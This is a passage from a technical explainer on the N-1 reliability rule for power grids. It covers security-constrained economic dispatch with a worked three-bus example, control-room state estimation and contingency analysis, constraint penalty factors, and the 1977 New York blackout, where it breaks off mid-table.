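The size of the harm matters only in a crude way. If a listed failure would push one line slightly above its emergency rating, the grid fails the test, just as it would if the failure blacked out a region. However, a blackout in a small town at the end of a single line can be acceptable.

The rules set no limit on the damage from failures beyond the list. NPCC's extreme contingencies include the loss of an entire power station, of every line leaving a substation, or of the gas supply to several plants. NERC adds wildfires, hurricanes and successful cyberattacks. It also classes the loss of two elements as extreme if the second fails before operators have readjusted the grid, so whether losing the same two lines counts as extreme can depend on the time between the failures. Planners must study the extreme events they expect to be most severe. If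 the results are bad enough, they must evaluate possible remedies, but neither set of rules requires them to adopt one.

Some failures are never studied. NPCC applies its list to a designated set of important elements. If a member becomes aware that the failure of another element would do significant harm outside the local area, it must protect the grid against that failure too. Under a footnote, however, members do not have to identify every such failure. This is understandable, since nobody could check them all, but it also gives members a reason not to look very hard.

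The studies also depend on assumptions about protective equipment. When one group of relays is out of service for ordinary maintenance, operators may assume that the remaining group will work as designed unless they have signs that it won't. The relays at Beck worked as designed in 1965 and still set off the blackout.

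## Writing the rule into the optimization

Testing the cheapest dispatch against each failure on the list, one at a time, shows which failures the grid would not survive, but it doesn't find the cheapest dispatch that would survive them all. Alsac and Stott (1974), in *Optimal Load Flow with Steady-State Security*, solved for that dispatch directly. They extended Dommel and Tinney's 1968 method for optimizing the intact grid by adding constraints for each outage on a list. The dispatch then stays within its limits both before and after any one of those outages.

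Grid operators now use a simpler relative of this calculation, security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED), and typically solve it every five minutes, according to *Scalable Corrective Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch (SCED) Considering Conflicting Contingencies* (Yu, Luh and Bragin, 2018).

### The dispatch problem with outages included

Engineers describe the network as a set of buses, the points where lines, plants and customers connect. Plant i produces Pᵢ megawatts at a cost of Cᵢ(Pᵢ) dollars an hour. The plants at bus n together produce Gₙ, and the customers there use dₙ. Line l carries a flow fₗ, which is negative if power runs against the direction chosen as positive. The line has a normal rating Fₗ and an emergency rating Eₗ. The letter k stands for any line whose loss is on the contingency list. The program looks for the outputs Pᵢ that minimize the total cost, ΣCᵢ(Pᵢ),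 under these constraints:

| Constraint | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| ΣPᵢ = Σdₙ | Generation equals demand (ignoring losses) |
| Pᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ Pᵢ ≤ Pᵢᵐᵃˣ | Every plant stays between its minimum and maximum output |
| fₗ = Σ PTDFₗₙ × (Gₙ − dₙ) | The flow on each line follows from what every bus adds to the grid or takes from it |
| −Fₗ ≤ fₗ ≤ Fₗ | With everything in service, every line stays within its normal rating |
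| −Eₗ ≤ fₗ + LODFₗₖ × fₖ ≤ Eₗ | After the loss of any listed line k, every other line stays within its emergency rating |

The last row is the N-1 criterion for lines. PTDF and LODF are fixed numbers that depend on the network's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. In this preventive version of the problem, the outputs Pᵢ are the same before and after an outage, so a single dispatch has to work for the intact grid and every outage on the list.

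The total cost includes only the cost of running the intact grid. Varawala, Dán and colleagues (2023), in *A generalised approach for efficient computation of look ahead security constrained optimal power flow*, give three reasons for this custom. The probability of a particular outage is hard to determine. It is also so low that costs after the outage would hardly change the answer. And if an outage happens, the operator will solve the problem again for the damaged grid within 5 to 15 minutes.

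These reasons justify ignoring fuel costs after an outage, but they would not justify ignoring a blackout, which could cost far more than any fuel saving. The constraints deal with blackouts by excluding every dispatch that would break a limit after a listed outage. In this pure form, no saving justifies an exception, although control-room software relaxes the constraints with penalty factors.

### A linear model of the flows

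The power flowing along a line depends on the voltage at each end and on the phase angle between them, which measures how far one voltage's wave runs ahead of the other's. The exact equations multiply the two voltages together and take the sine of the angle, so doubling a plant's output doesn't exactly double its effect on a line.

SCED programs usually replace these equations with a linear approximation that sets every voltage to its nominal value, ignores resistance, and treats the sine of the angle as equal to the angle. The sine approximation is off by about 0.5 percent at 10 degrees and 5 percent at 30 degrees. The flow on a line is then proportional to the angle between its ends divided by the line's reactance, which is the largest part of its impedance. Engineers call this the DC power flow because the equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit, although the grid still carries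 alternating current.

In a linear model, the effects of separate plants and customers add up. A power transfer distribution factor, PTDFₗₙ, is the share of a megawatt that flows on line l when a plant injects it at bus n and a customer withdraws it at a fixed reference bus. Once a computer has calculated these factors for a network, it can find the flows for any dispatch by multiplying and adding.

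When a line trips, the network changes and so do the factors. Calculating a new set for every outage would mean inverting a large matrix each time. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) avoids this by treating the lost line as a small correction to the original matrix. Line outage distribution factors use the same idea. LODFₗₖ is the share of line k's flow that moves to line l when line k trips, and a program can calculate it from the intact network.

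To see how, suppose that line k stays in service while a plant injects an extra T megawatts at its sending end and a customer withdraws them at its receiving end. For one value of T, line k carries exactly T. All the injected power then passes through line k, and the rest of the grid carries the flows it would carry if the line were gone. Let p be the share of such a transfer that flows on line k, and q the share that flows on line l. Line k carries fₖ + pT, and setting this equal to T gives T = fₖ / (1 − p). Line l gains qT, so:

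LODFₗₖ = q / (1 − p)

If line k is the only connection between two parts of the grid, p is 1 and the formula divides by zero, so programs have to treat such outages separately. *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center* (2026), which uses these factors to work out how large a data centre a grid can supply, includes only outages that leave the grid in one piece.

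### Three buses in a triangle

Suppose three identical lines join buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle. Each line has a normal rating of 180 MW and an emergency rating of 200 MW. A plant at bus 1 produces power for $20 per megawatt-hour, and a plant at bus 3 produces it for $50. Customers at bus 3 use 300 MW, which either plant could generate alone. Bus 2 has no plant and no customers.

Power from bus 1 can reach bus 3 on the direct line or through bus 2. The route through bus 2 has twice the reactance, so it carries a third of the power and the direct line carries two thirds. The cheapest dispatch depends on which limits apply:

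| Limits applied | Plant at bus 1 | Plant at bus 3 | Flow on the direct line | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 300 MW | 0 MW | 200 MW | $6,000 |
| Normal ratings | 270 MW | 30 MW | 180 MW | $6,900 |
| Normal ratings and N-1 | 200 MW | 100 MW | 133 MW | $9,000 |

With normal ratings alone, the direct line is full at 180 MW and the route through bus 2 carries 90 MW. The direct line carries p = 2/3 of a transfer from bus 1 to bus 3, and each of the other lines carries q = 1/3. The outage factor for losing the direct line is therefore (1/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 1, because the power has only one other route. If the direct line trips, each surviving line would carry 90 + 1 × 180 = 270 MW, which is 35 percent more than its emergency rating.

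If the plant at bus 1 produces P₁, the flow after this outage is P₁/3 + 1 × 2P₁/3 = P₁. This flow must not exceed 200 MW, so P₁ must not exceed 200 MW either. Losing either line through bus 2 gives the same limit, because the direct line then has to carry all of P₁.

The N-1 dispatch loads the direct line to only 74 percent of its normal rating, but it leaves no slack for the imagined outage, when the surviving route would carry its full emergency rating of 200 MW. If the lines could actually carry only 190 MW, the dispatch would not be secure, and the calculation would not reveal this. The minimizer uses all of the emergency rating, just as it used all of the normal rating when that was the only limit.

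Protection is expensive here, at $2,100 an hour, because the triangle has so few routes. In *Applications of Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flows*, Capitanescu, Glavic and colleagues compared the same kinds of dispatch on a 60-bus test grid with 12 possible outages. The cheapest dispatch cost $9,560 an hour without protection and $10,126 with it, an increase of 5.9 percent. They used the same limits before and after an outage, which is stricter than letting lines run up to their emergency ratings, so the increase may be an overestimate.

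This is the cost of being ready for an outage, which is different from the cost of running a grid after one. Swarup (2006) calculated the latter in *Swarm intelligence approach to the solution of optimal power flow*, using a 30-bus test grid that he credits to Alsac and Stott. The cheapest dispatch he found cost about $801 an hour on the intact grid and about $812 an hour with one line out and another line's limit cut by more than half.

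### What a limit is worth

The shadow price of a limit is how much the lowest possible cost would fall if the limit were one unit looser. If all three emergency ratings in the triangle rose from 200 to 201 MW, the plant at bus 1 could produce one more megawatt and the plant at bus 3 one less, saving $50 − $20 = $30 an hour, so the shadow price is $30 per megawatt-hour. Raising the rating of one line alone would save nothing, because the other two would still limit the plant at bus 1 to 200 MW.

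Shadow prices also make electricity prices differ by location. In many electricity markets, the price at a bus is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. At bus 1, the local plant can supply it for $20. At bus 3, it must come from the $50 plant because the emergency limit allows no more power from bus 1. The $30 difference is the shadow price of that limit. All three lines are in service and below their normal ratings, so the difference comes entirely from guarding against an outage that has not happened.

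With normal ratings alone, one more megawatt of rating on the direct line would allow 1.5 MW more from bus 1, since only two thirds of that plant's power uses the line. The shadow price is therefore 1.5 × $30 = $45. The price at bus 2 would be $35, the average of the two plants' costs. Sending a megawatt there from bus 1 adds a third of a megawatt to the full direct line, and sending it from bus 3 takes a third off, so supplying half a megawatt from each plant leaves the line's flow unchanged.

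Under N-1, customers at bus 3 pay $15,000 an hour for their 300 MW, while the plants receive $4,000 and $5,000. The remaining $6,000, which is 200 MW times the $30 shadow price, goes to the market operator. Producing the power still costs $9,000, which doesn't include that $6,000.

### Allowing time for a correction

Yu and colleagues credit Monticelli, Pereira and Granville (1987) with the corrective version of the problem, in which plants may change their output after an outage. For each outage k, the program also chooses a set of outputs Pᵢᵏ, subject to |Pᵢᵏ − Pᵢ| ≤ Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the most that plant i can change its output in the time available.

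If every Δᵢ is zero, the corrective problem is the same as the preventive one, so the corrective dispatch never costs more than the preventive dispatch. It also never costs less than a dispatch that ignores outages. On the 60-bus grid, Capitanescu and colleagues let each plant move by up to a tenth of its range after an outage. The corrective dispatch cost $9,619 an hour, 0.6 percent more than the dispatch that ignores outages.

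Suppose the lines in the triangle can carry 240 MW for a few minutes, and in that time the plant at bus 3 can add 40 MW while the plant at bus 1 cuts the same amount. Immediately after an outage, the surviving route carries P₁, which must not exceed 240 MW. After the correction, it carries P₁ − 40, which must not exceed 200 MW. Both conditions allow up to 240 MW from bus 1, so the plant at bus 3 has to make only 60 MW. The cost falls to $7,800 an hour, $1,200 less than under the preventive rule.

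The prices at buses 1 and 3 stay at $20 and $50, because the expensive plant still supplies the last megawatt at bus 3. Customers still pay $15,000, and at first the whole saving goes to the market operator.

Both conditions matter. Suppose the plant at bus 3 could add 100 MW, and the program checked only the flows after the correction. It would choose 270 MW from bus 1 at a cost of $6,900, the same dispatch as with no protection against outages. An outage would then put 270 MW on lines that can carry only 240 MW, even briefly, and they might trip before the plants could respond. The improved version that Yu and colleagues describe therefore requires the flow to be within a short-term emergency rating right after the outage and within a long-term one 15 minutes later.

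Generator outages always require some correction. When a plant fails, the others no longer meet demand at their old outputs, so the preventive problem has no solution unless automatic responses or separate reserve requirements make up the shortfall. A corrective program can represent these outages directly. Yu and colleagues allow the remaining plants 10 minutes to replace the lost output.

If the plant at bus 3 added only 20 MW, the surviving route would still carry 220 MW when the short-term rating expired. A program may also produce a plan that slightly adjusts dozens of plants, which operators might not be able to carry out in time. In *State-of-the-art, challenges, and future trends in security constrained optimal power flow*, Capitanescu, Martinez Ramos and colleagues list the use of a limited number of corrective actions among the open issues in formulating the problem. Capitanescu,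 Glavic and colleagues warned that relying too much on correction considerably increases the risk of blackouts, and expected operators to settle on a mix of the two approaches.

### Finding the outages that matter

The full problem is very large for a real grid. A standard model of the Polish grid has 2,383 buses and 2,896 lines. For each line that could be lost, the flow on the other 2,895 must stay within limits in both directions, which adds up to almost 16.8 million inequalities. Most of them don't affect the answer. In the preventive test on 60 buses, only 3 of the 12 outages affected the cheapest dispatch.

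In early programs, people selected the limits. *Security constrained dispatch at the New York Power Pool* describes the system that the state's utilities were using by 1982. The computer monitored 228 lines and transformers, at voltages from 69 to 765 kV, and the dispatcher chose which line limits to include in the optimization. Including only some limits probably kept the problem small enough for the computers of the time, but a limit the dispatcher overlooked did not constrain the program.

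Later programs select the limits themselves, in rounds:

1. Solve the dispatch with the normal ratings only.
2. Calculate the flows that would follow each listed outage.
3. Add the limits that some outage would break.
4. Solve again, and repeat until no listed outage breaks a limit.

In the triangle, the program starts with 270 MW from bus 1. The first check shows that any outage would put 270 MW on the surviving route, breaking 4 of the 12 post-outage limits. Once the program adds those 4 limits, bus 1's output falls to 200 MW. The next check shows no violations, so the program never adds the other 8.

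The final dispatch costs the same as if the program had included every limit from the start. Leaving out a limit cannot raise the minimum cost, so if the cheapest dispatch under some of the limits also satisfies the rest, no cheaper dispatch can satisfy them all. Screening is therefore safe for the linear problem, as long as the program checks the entire list at the end.

For corrective dispatch, the check is harder because the program must determine whether the plants could reach an acceptable position in time. One common method, Benders decomposition, solves a small separate problem for each outage. If the plants could not reach such a position, the method rules out that dispatch by adding an inequality to the main problem. Capitanescu and colleagues report good results with it but note that its guarantee requires a convex problem, one in which any mixture of two acceptable solutions is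 also acceptable. The linear model is convex, but problems that use the exact alternating-current (AC) equations generally are not.

Sometimes no single dispatch can prepare the grid for every outage on the list. For example, the grid might be able to survive either of two outages, but only with a different dispatch for each. Earlier methods removed such conflicting outages from the problem. Yu and colleagues instead kept them and put a high penalty on every violation, in a test on the Polish grid with 96 line outages and 4 generator outages. The dispatch cost 3.3 percent more than with the conflicting outages removed, but the total penalty for violations fell by 54 percent. Neither approach could meet the N-1 criterion, so the operator has to decide how much more to pay to get closer to it.

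Yu and colleagues also solved the corrective problem for all 2,896 line outages. Their first version took almost 22 minutes, too long for a dispatch that changes every five minutes. They cut this to 1 minute 51 seconds by reusing one small problem for each outage and spreading the work over 24 processor cores.

### What the linear model leaves out

*Security-Constrained Operation of IBR-Dominated Power Systems* (She, 2026), a review of the field, describes the linear model with its two kinds of distribution factors as the common choice for large-scale scheduling. The model omits voltage levels, reactive power and everything that happens between an outage and the next steady state.

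Voltage can be the tighter limit. Capitanescu and colleagues used the full AC equations to calculate how much more power one area of the 60-bus grid could send to another. They found 807 MW for the intact grid and 173 MW under the N-1 criterion, with the current on a single line setting the limit in both cases. When they removed the current limits, the N-1 figure rose to 616 MW, where an outage would pull one bus down to its minimum voltage. A linear model cannot represent that limit because it holds every voltage at its nominal value.

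SCED represents voltage and stability limits only as maximum flows, which engineers calculate in separate studies. The dispatch therefore depends on the accuracy of those studies, and a limit calculated for one pattern of generation and demand may be wrong for another.

She distinguishes static from dynamic security. A grid is statically secure if an acceptable steady state exists after each outage, and dynamically secure if the grid also behaves acceptably while reaching that state. The SCED constraints cover only static security. Planning studies before the 1965 blackout had a similar gap.

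Stability is difficult to include in the optimization because it depends on how the grid behaves over time. Engineers have often simulated a dispatch, adjusted it if the generators fell out of step, and simulated it again. *Stability-Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, by Gan, Thomas and Zimmerman, instead converts the equations of motion into algebraic constraints and adds them to the optimization. The paper demonstrates this on a 162-bus system, which is small compared with the Polish grid.

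Frequency is easier, because a simple model of the whole grid captures much of its behaviour. When a plant producing P MW fails, the frequency initially falls at f₀P / 2H hertz per second, where f₀ is the nominal frequency and H is the energy stored in the rotating machines, in megawatt-seconds. If H is 100,000 and a 1,000 MW plant fails on a 60-hertz grid, the frequency starts to fall at 0.3 hertz per second. Schedulers can cap this rate, so that the program keeps enough rotating machines running or limits the largest plant's output. Solar farms and batteries connect through electronic inverters, whose response depends on their control settings. She argues that schedulers will increasingly have to choose those settings along with the dispatch.

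### What solvers could do in 2025 and 2026

Computers can now check outages in a linear model very quickly. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) reports more than a million power-flow calculations per second on grids of several thousand buses, using graphics processors (GPUs) and distribution factors extended to reflect voltage. At that speed, checking all 2,896 Polish line outages once would take about three milliseconds.

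The optimization can be fairly small once screening has removed the limits that don't matter. One test case in *Accelerating a Linear Programming Algorithm on AMD GPUs* (2025), a real SCED problem from the energy company Gridmatic, has 17,682 variables and 17,706 constraints. Some researchers train neural networks to help solve such problems faster.

The full AC problem remains much harder. The US Department of Energy set up a series of competitions, the Grid Optimization Challenges, to encourage methods that could solve it at realistic scale. But many existing tools still rely on linear simplifications, according to *GPU-Accelerated Optimization Solver for Unit Commitment in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025). *Rapid Concurrent GPU-CPU Solvers for Scalable Unit Commitment in Large Power Grids* (2026) still describes practical methods for the full problem as computationally demanding.

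Pacaud, Nurkanović and colleagues (2025), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Method on GPU for Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, solved a corrective AC problem with 500 buses, 256 outages and almost a million variables. Their program took 171 seconds on a GPU, while Knitro, an established commercial solver, took more than three hours on an ordinary processor. The comparison is imperfect because the results table lists that Knitro run as a failure, although it reached the same cost. The new program took about 19 minutes on an ordinary processor, so the GPU accounts for only part of the speedup.

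The results were weaker on larger grids. The program took 226 seconds on a grid with 2,869 buses and only 16 outages, whereas in 2018 the linear model had already handled all 2,896 line outages on a grid of similar size in half that time. The program failed to find a solution for a grid with 2,000 buses and 16 outages, and Pacaud and colleagues acknowledge that it does not converge consistently on bigger problems.

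Adding stability checks takes longer still, even when the program only checks each case separately. *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) examined 57,122 cases with one or two failures and tested whether each had an acceptable power flow, whether the grid stayed connected and whether small oscillations would die out. About 10 percent of the cases failed. This took five hours on eight machines with 48 processor cores each. A SCED program that runs every five minutes would have produced 60 dispatches in that time.

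## The control-room loop that applies the rule

Control rooms use several programs for secure dispatch. A state estimator works out the grid's present condition from meter readings, contingency analysis simulates the listed failures, and SCED adjusts the plants' output so that none of those failures would overload a line. Li and Hedman (2018) describe this sequence as standard industry practice. SCED uses the linear approximation, while contingency analysis generally uses the full alternating-current equations, so operators can check SCED's results against a more accurate model.

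### Who does what

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) counts 180 transmission operators and 18 reliability coordinators in North America. A transmission operator runs the lines and substations in its own area and sets their limits. A reliability coordinator oversees a whole region, sets the limits that protect it from cascading failures, and can order transmission operators to act. Only the coordinator can see when flows in one operator's area are causing problems in another's.

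A market operator runs SCED and calculates prices. PJM and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) each serve as both market operator and reliability coordinator. Under ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2007* (2025), the person at the transmission and security desk must ensure that the most severe single contingency would not cause instability, uncontrolled separation or a cascade.

People still take most control actions, often by phoning a plant or another control room. The main exception is automatic generation control, which adjusts plants between SCED runs to hold the frequency steady. Anderson and colleagues report that US operators usually come from line crews or from running reactors and power systems on naval ships. Operators put reliability first whatever the cost and distrust unfamiliar tools, while engineers tend to look for the cheapest solution.

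NERC requires transmission operators and reliability coordinators to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes. Most do it every five minutes, which leaves time to fix a failed program and still meet the deadline.

### Estimating the state of the grid

Meters in the field send thousands of readings every few seconds. Some are missing or wrong, and even good ones disagree slightly. The state estimator looks for the set of bus voltages and phase angles that fits them best, usually by minimizing

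Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a reading, x is a possible state of the grid, hᵢ(x) is what the meter should read in that state, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. Meters with smaller typical errors therefore get more weight.

In the three-bus triangle, suppose the plant at bus 1 produces 200 MW. The direct line carries 133 MW and the route through bus 2 carries 67 MW, but the meter on the direct line has failed and reads zero. If the three meters are normally equally accurate, the best fit is an output of 143 MW. This fit implies 95 MW on the direct line, so the zero reading has the largest error. The estimator discards it, solves again and gets 200 MW. Without the meter on the route through bus 2, the estimator could detect that the other two readings conflict but not which one is wrong.

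PJM typically has a new estimate every minute (PJM, 2025). The estimate's accuracy depends on the network model, which includes the status of every line and breaker. Suppose a neighbouring utility owns the line from bus 2 to bus 3. The line has tripped, but the operator's model still shows it in service, and the operator's only working meter is at the plant. The estimator calculates a flow of 133 MW on the direct line, but that line is carrying all 200 MW, above its normal rating of 180 MW. The dispatch appears to meet the N-1 criterion, but losing the direct line would cut bus 3 off from the plant at bus 1.

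More meters or a prompt report from the neighbour would expose this error. ps-wiki's *Security Constrained Economic Dispatch* quotes PJM as saying that its model depends on data from transmission owners, generation owners and neighbouring grids. Stale data can be harder to notice than missing data because a frozen reading remains plausible until conditions change.

Real-time contingency analysis cannot run properly without a usable solution from the estimator, and an estimator failure contributed to the 2003 blackout. ERCOT's *Operating Procedure Manual* (2026) has a procedure for outages of both tools, and NERC tracks such outages across the industry. NERC staff described the number of outages as stable at its *9th Annual Monitoring and Situational Awareness Conference* (2021). GE Vernova (2025), which makes grid software, offers a backup estimator that uses synchronized measurements of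 voltage and current and can produce a solution in less than a second.

### Simulating the failures

Contingency analysis starts from the estimated state, removes the equipment that one listed failure would take out, and calculates the new flows and voltages. It repeats this for every failure on the list. When a line fails, the simulation usually leaves every plant's output unchanged. When a plant fails, the simulation divides the lost output among the others in set proportions.

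The contingency lists and cycle times vary widely among operators. In the late 2010s, MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, simulated more than 11,500 contingencies every four minutes, and PJM simulated about 6,000 every minute. California's operator simulated about 2,200 every five minutes, while New England's ran its analysis every six minutes. More recently, Anderson and colleagues report over 9,000 contingencies per run for a coordinator covering the western grid. California's cycle is still five minutes, according to CAISO's *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability*.

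According to Anderson and colleagues, these lists commonly include only equipment above 99 kV and generators of at least 50 MW, so a smaller component can matter without appearing in the results.

Operators compare the results with their own estimates. In one training example, one of three parallel lines is out of service and the other two are each at 70 percent of their limit. An operator can work out mentally that losing one of these would load the other to 140 percent. The program calculates 134.8 percent, presumably because other routes pick up some of the flow.

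Sometimes the program cannot find a solution to the equations for a contingency. Operators treat this as a possible voltage collapse and usually call an engineer at once, because the cause could equally be an error in the model.

Contingency analysis can find no violations and still miss instability, because most of it tests only static security, the steady state after a failure. Operators need separate stability programs to simulate the seconds between the failure and that steady state. Contingency analysis also generally doesn't simulate cascades. If one failure would overload a second line, the program reports the overload but doesn't remove that line to check what would happen next.

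### Choosing the limits and dispatching the plants

The analysis gives operators a list of predicted overloads. They then choose which of the exceeded limits SCED must respect, which is called activating a constraint. Under the Texas procedure in ERCOT (2026), one condition for activation is that some plant has a shift factor of at least 2 percent, because redispatching plants with less effect would barely help. A 2 percent shift factor means that changing the plant's output by 100 MW would change the flow on the line by 2 MW.

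The operator also checks whether a prearranged remedy exists for the overload. If not, the operator activates the constraint and watches whether the plants follow their new instructions. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) allows the operator to lower the limit in SCED to as little as 95 percent of the rating if the flow stays too high even though plants that could reduce it are available. If the constraint needs control within the next five minutes, the operator manually reruns contingency analysis and SCED.

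At PJM, SCED starts automatically every five minutes and sets plant outputs for eight to ten minutes ahead. It first estimates each plant's output five minutes from now. A plant that is producing 200 MW and can change by 4 MW a minute can reach anything from 180 to 220 MW in that time. If its last instruction was 250 MW, SCED estimates that it will reach 220 MW and plans the following five minutes from there.

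A dispatcher enters several adjustments to the demand forecast, and each run produces a solution for each one. PJM then sends the plants instructions based on an approved solution. The software finds the cheapest dispatch for a given forecast and set of constraints, but people adjust the forecast, activate the constraints and can reject the solution. The next round of contingency analysis tests the new dispatch with the full equations.

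If PJM cannot approve a new solution, the previous instructions stay in force while demand and flows continue to change. If PJM fails to produce dispatch rates for seven or more of the twelve intervals in an hour, it suspends the real-time market for pricing purposes. ERCOT (2026) has a separate procedure for maintaining frequency when SCED fails.

### The price of breaking a limit

Written as a strict inequality, a limit that no available dispatch can meet would leave SCED with no solution at all. Operators need instructions for the plants even then, so grid operators' software allows violations at a price. For an emergency rating, the constraint becomes

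fₗ + LODFₗₖ × fₖ ≤ Eₗ + s, with s ≥ 0

The program adds a penalty factor times s to the cost it is minimizing, where s is the number of megawatts by which the flow would exceed the limit. Li and Hedman point out that the program can then always return a dispatch and identify the limits that dispatch breaks.

In PJM's real-time market, the default penalty factor is $2,000 per megawatt-hour. In the N-1 dispatch for the triangle, holding the limit cost only $30 per megawatt-hour, so a penalty of $2,000 would not have changed the answer. The cost rises steeply when the only plants available have little effect on the overloaded line. PJM calculates it as

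(plant's offer price − system energy price) / shift factor

Suppose energy costs $50 per megawatt-hour, and the only plant that can relieve the line costs $150 and has a shift factor of 4 percent. Cutting the line's flow by 10 MW requires 250 MW more from this plant, at an extra cost of $25,000 an hour. Accepting a 10 MW violation adds only $20,000 to the program's total, so SCED does not increase the plant's output and lets the flow exceed the limit.

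PJM can respond by raising the penalty factor for that constraint. Its staff usually set the penalty 25 percent above the cost of the plant they need. Here that cost is $2,500 per megawatt-hour, so the penalty would be $3,125, and SCED would then use the plant. Staff can also lower a penalty factor so that an expensive plant that does little to relieve the constraint doesn't set the price.

The penalty is therefore an administrative choice, not an estimate of the damage a cascade would do. In Texas, the state utility commission must approve both the caps on shadow prices and the method for setting them, under ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025). SCED cannot meet some limits at all. ERCOT's *Change to maximum shadow prices for constraints previously determined as irresolvable* (2025) describes an annual review of whether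 SCED can now resolve them.

PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors*, part of its market rules, sets a much higher default penalty for the day-ahead dispatch, $30,000 per megawatt-hour. On 27 January 2026, during the week of Winter Storm Fern, PJM cut this to $2,000 for a list of constraints that had made valid solutions difficult to reach (PJM, 2026).

Constraint violations are common in the real-time software. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, lists 22,551 in the first half of 2026, up from 11,972 a year earlier. Each is one constraint violated in one market interval. Penalty factors accounted for $14.75 of the average real-time energy price of $72.54 per megawatt-hour, or about $6 billion in total.

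The grid may have been secure during these violations, because PJM often lowers a line's limit in SCED, typically by 5 percent. It had done so for 8,509 of the 8,920 violations on 500 kV equipment. With a 5 percent reduction, a flow at 97 percent of the actual rating counts as a violation. The monitor objects that PJM does this to trigger the penalty prices, and considers about 94 percent of the resulting penalties incorrect. Some margin may still be justified, since plants can respond slowly and the linear model is approximate, but customers pay for it when the penalty sets the price.

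These programs put a price on violating even the requirement that generation equal demand. In May 2024, Texas stakeholders endorsed a rule that lets ERCOT release reserves manually after repeated violations of that balance, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Technical Advisory Committee Briefs* (2024).

### When dispatch is not enough

A violation in SCED does not excuse operators from the reliability rules. They have to find another remedy, and Anderson and colleagues divide the options into three groups:

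- **Actions without a direct cost.** Operators can switch equipment that supports voltage, adjust generators' voltage settings, or switch lines in or out of service.
- **Actions that raise the cost of generation.** They can change plants' output, start or stop plants, curtail renewable generation, or reschedule trades with neighbouring grids.
- **Load shedding.** They can disconnect customers at locations where this relieves the problem.

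Before acting, an operator generally simulates the plan on the grid's current state, tests it against other contingencies, and submits it to the reliability coordinator for approval. These checks matter because an obvious remedy can make things worse. For instance, adjusting transformers to raise a low voltage can cause a voltage collapse, and most US utilities tell operators not to do it.

Texas operators sometimes use a form of corrective security in which they rely on a remedial action plan, a set of steps they would take after a failure. They can then allow a higher predicted flow, but must activate the constraint if that flow reaches 98 percent of the load shed rating, which is higher than the emergency rating.

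If a violation could lead to a cascade, operators usually have 15 minutes to end it, by shedding load if necessary. PJM's *Emergency Operations* (2021) provides for a warning that customers may lose power after a contingency, and for a separate analysis of whether an extreme overload would cascade. PJM also maintains tables that allocate manual load shedding in advance, so operators do not have to negotiate shares during an emergency.

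### Automatic defences

Some failures develop too fast for the control-room loop to respond. In the earlier frequency example, a 1,000 MW loss made the frequency fall at 0.3 hertz per second. At that rate it would drop from 60 to 59.5 hertz in less than two seconds if nothing slowed it.

Governors and reserves normally stop the fall in frequency. If they don't, underfrequency load shedding automatically disconnects blocks of customers in steps, the first typically at 59.5 hertz or slightly below. The substation relays that do this measure the frequency locally and need no instruction from the control room, so they can work even when the estimator, SCED and communications have all failed.

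North American planners generally design these relays for a shortage of up to about a quarter of the demand in an isolated area. In the invented city with three lines, losing every line under the N-1 dispatch would remove 190 MW of the 325 MW supply, or 58 percent, a shortage too large for a typical scheme to handle.

The relay settings also need care. If generators' protection disconnects them before the relays have shed enough load, the shortage grows. Shedding too much load can push the frequency too high. Disconnecting a neighbourhood with many rooftop solar panels removes generation along with demand, so it may help much less than planners expected. The relays also cannot relieve an overloaded line or a falling voltage while the frequency is normal.

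Special protection schemes, which NERC now calls remedial action schemes, are designed for particular failures. Like the prearranged signal in the invented city, they allow heavier use of the same lines but depend on the signal arriving. A false signal disconnects generation for no reason. A scheme can also do harm when it works as designed, as the automatic shutdown of Muddy Run did in 1967.

Contingency analysis may also predict a scheme's behaviour wrongly. Suppose a scheme trips a plant if the voltage stays below 90 percent of nominal for half a second. After a line fails, the voltage drops to 85 percent for one second and then settles at 93 percent. Contingency analysis calculates only the final 93 percent, so it models the plant as still connected. On the real grid the scheme would trip the plant, and operators would lose both a line and a plant when they had prepared to lose only the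 line.

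## Blackouts in which the rule was not kept

In a 2023 article, Florin Capitanescu divided blackouts into two classes. In the first, operators had not kept the grid N-1 secure, or had responded too slowly or badly after a failure. In the second, several components failed in a combination that nobody had designed or operated the grid to survive. He puts many of the large blackouts since 1965 in the first class and argues that N-1 security would have prevented them.

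Official investigators found that operators had failed to keep the N-1 rule before the blackouts in New York in 1977, Ohio in 2003 and southern California in 2011. The New York operators missed a deadline, the Ohio operators lacked data, and the California operators relied on studies that left out equipment on neighbouring grids.

### New York, 1977: two lightning strikes

On the evening of 13 July 1977, customers of Consolidated Edison (Con Edison) in New York City and Westchester County were using 6,091 MW. The company's own plants supplied 3,891 MW of this. The rest came from elsewhere in the state and from Canada, because imported power was cheaper than burning oil in the city. Then a thunderstorm reached the lines north of the city. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *The Con Edison Power Failure of July 13 and 14, 1977* (1978), a staff report, reconstructs what happened next:

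| Time | What the city lost | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8:37 p.m. | Two 345 kV lines, a nuclear plant producing 883 MW, and a western tie bringing in 427 MW | Lightning, and an error in the design of a relay circuit |
| 8:56 p.m. | A second western tie, bringing in 1,044 MW, and a line from the north | Lightning, and a bent contact in a relay |
| 9:19 p.m. | Another line from the north, carrying 1,202 MW | Overload; the line probably sagged into a tree |
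| 9:22 p.m. | The tie to Long Island, bringing in 520 MW | Long Island's operator opened it to protect his own grid |
| 9:29 p.m. | The tie to New Jersey, bringing in 1,150 MW, and the last two lines from the north | Equipment failure under heavy overload |

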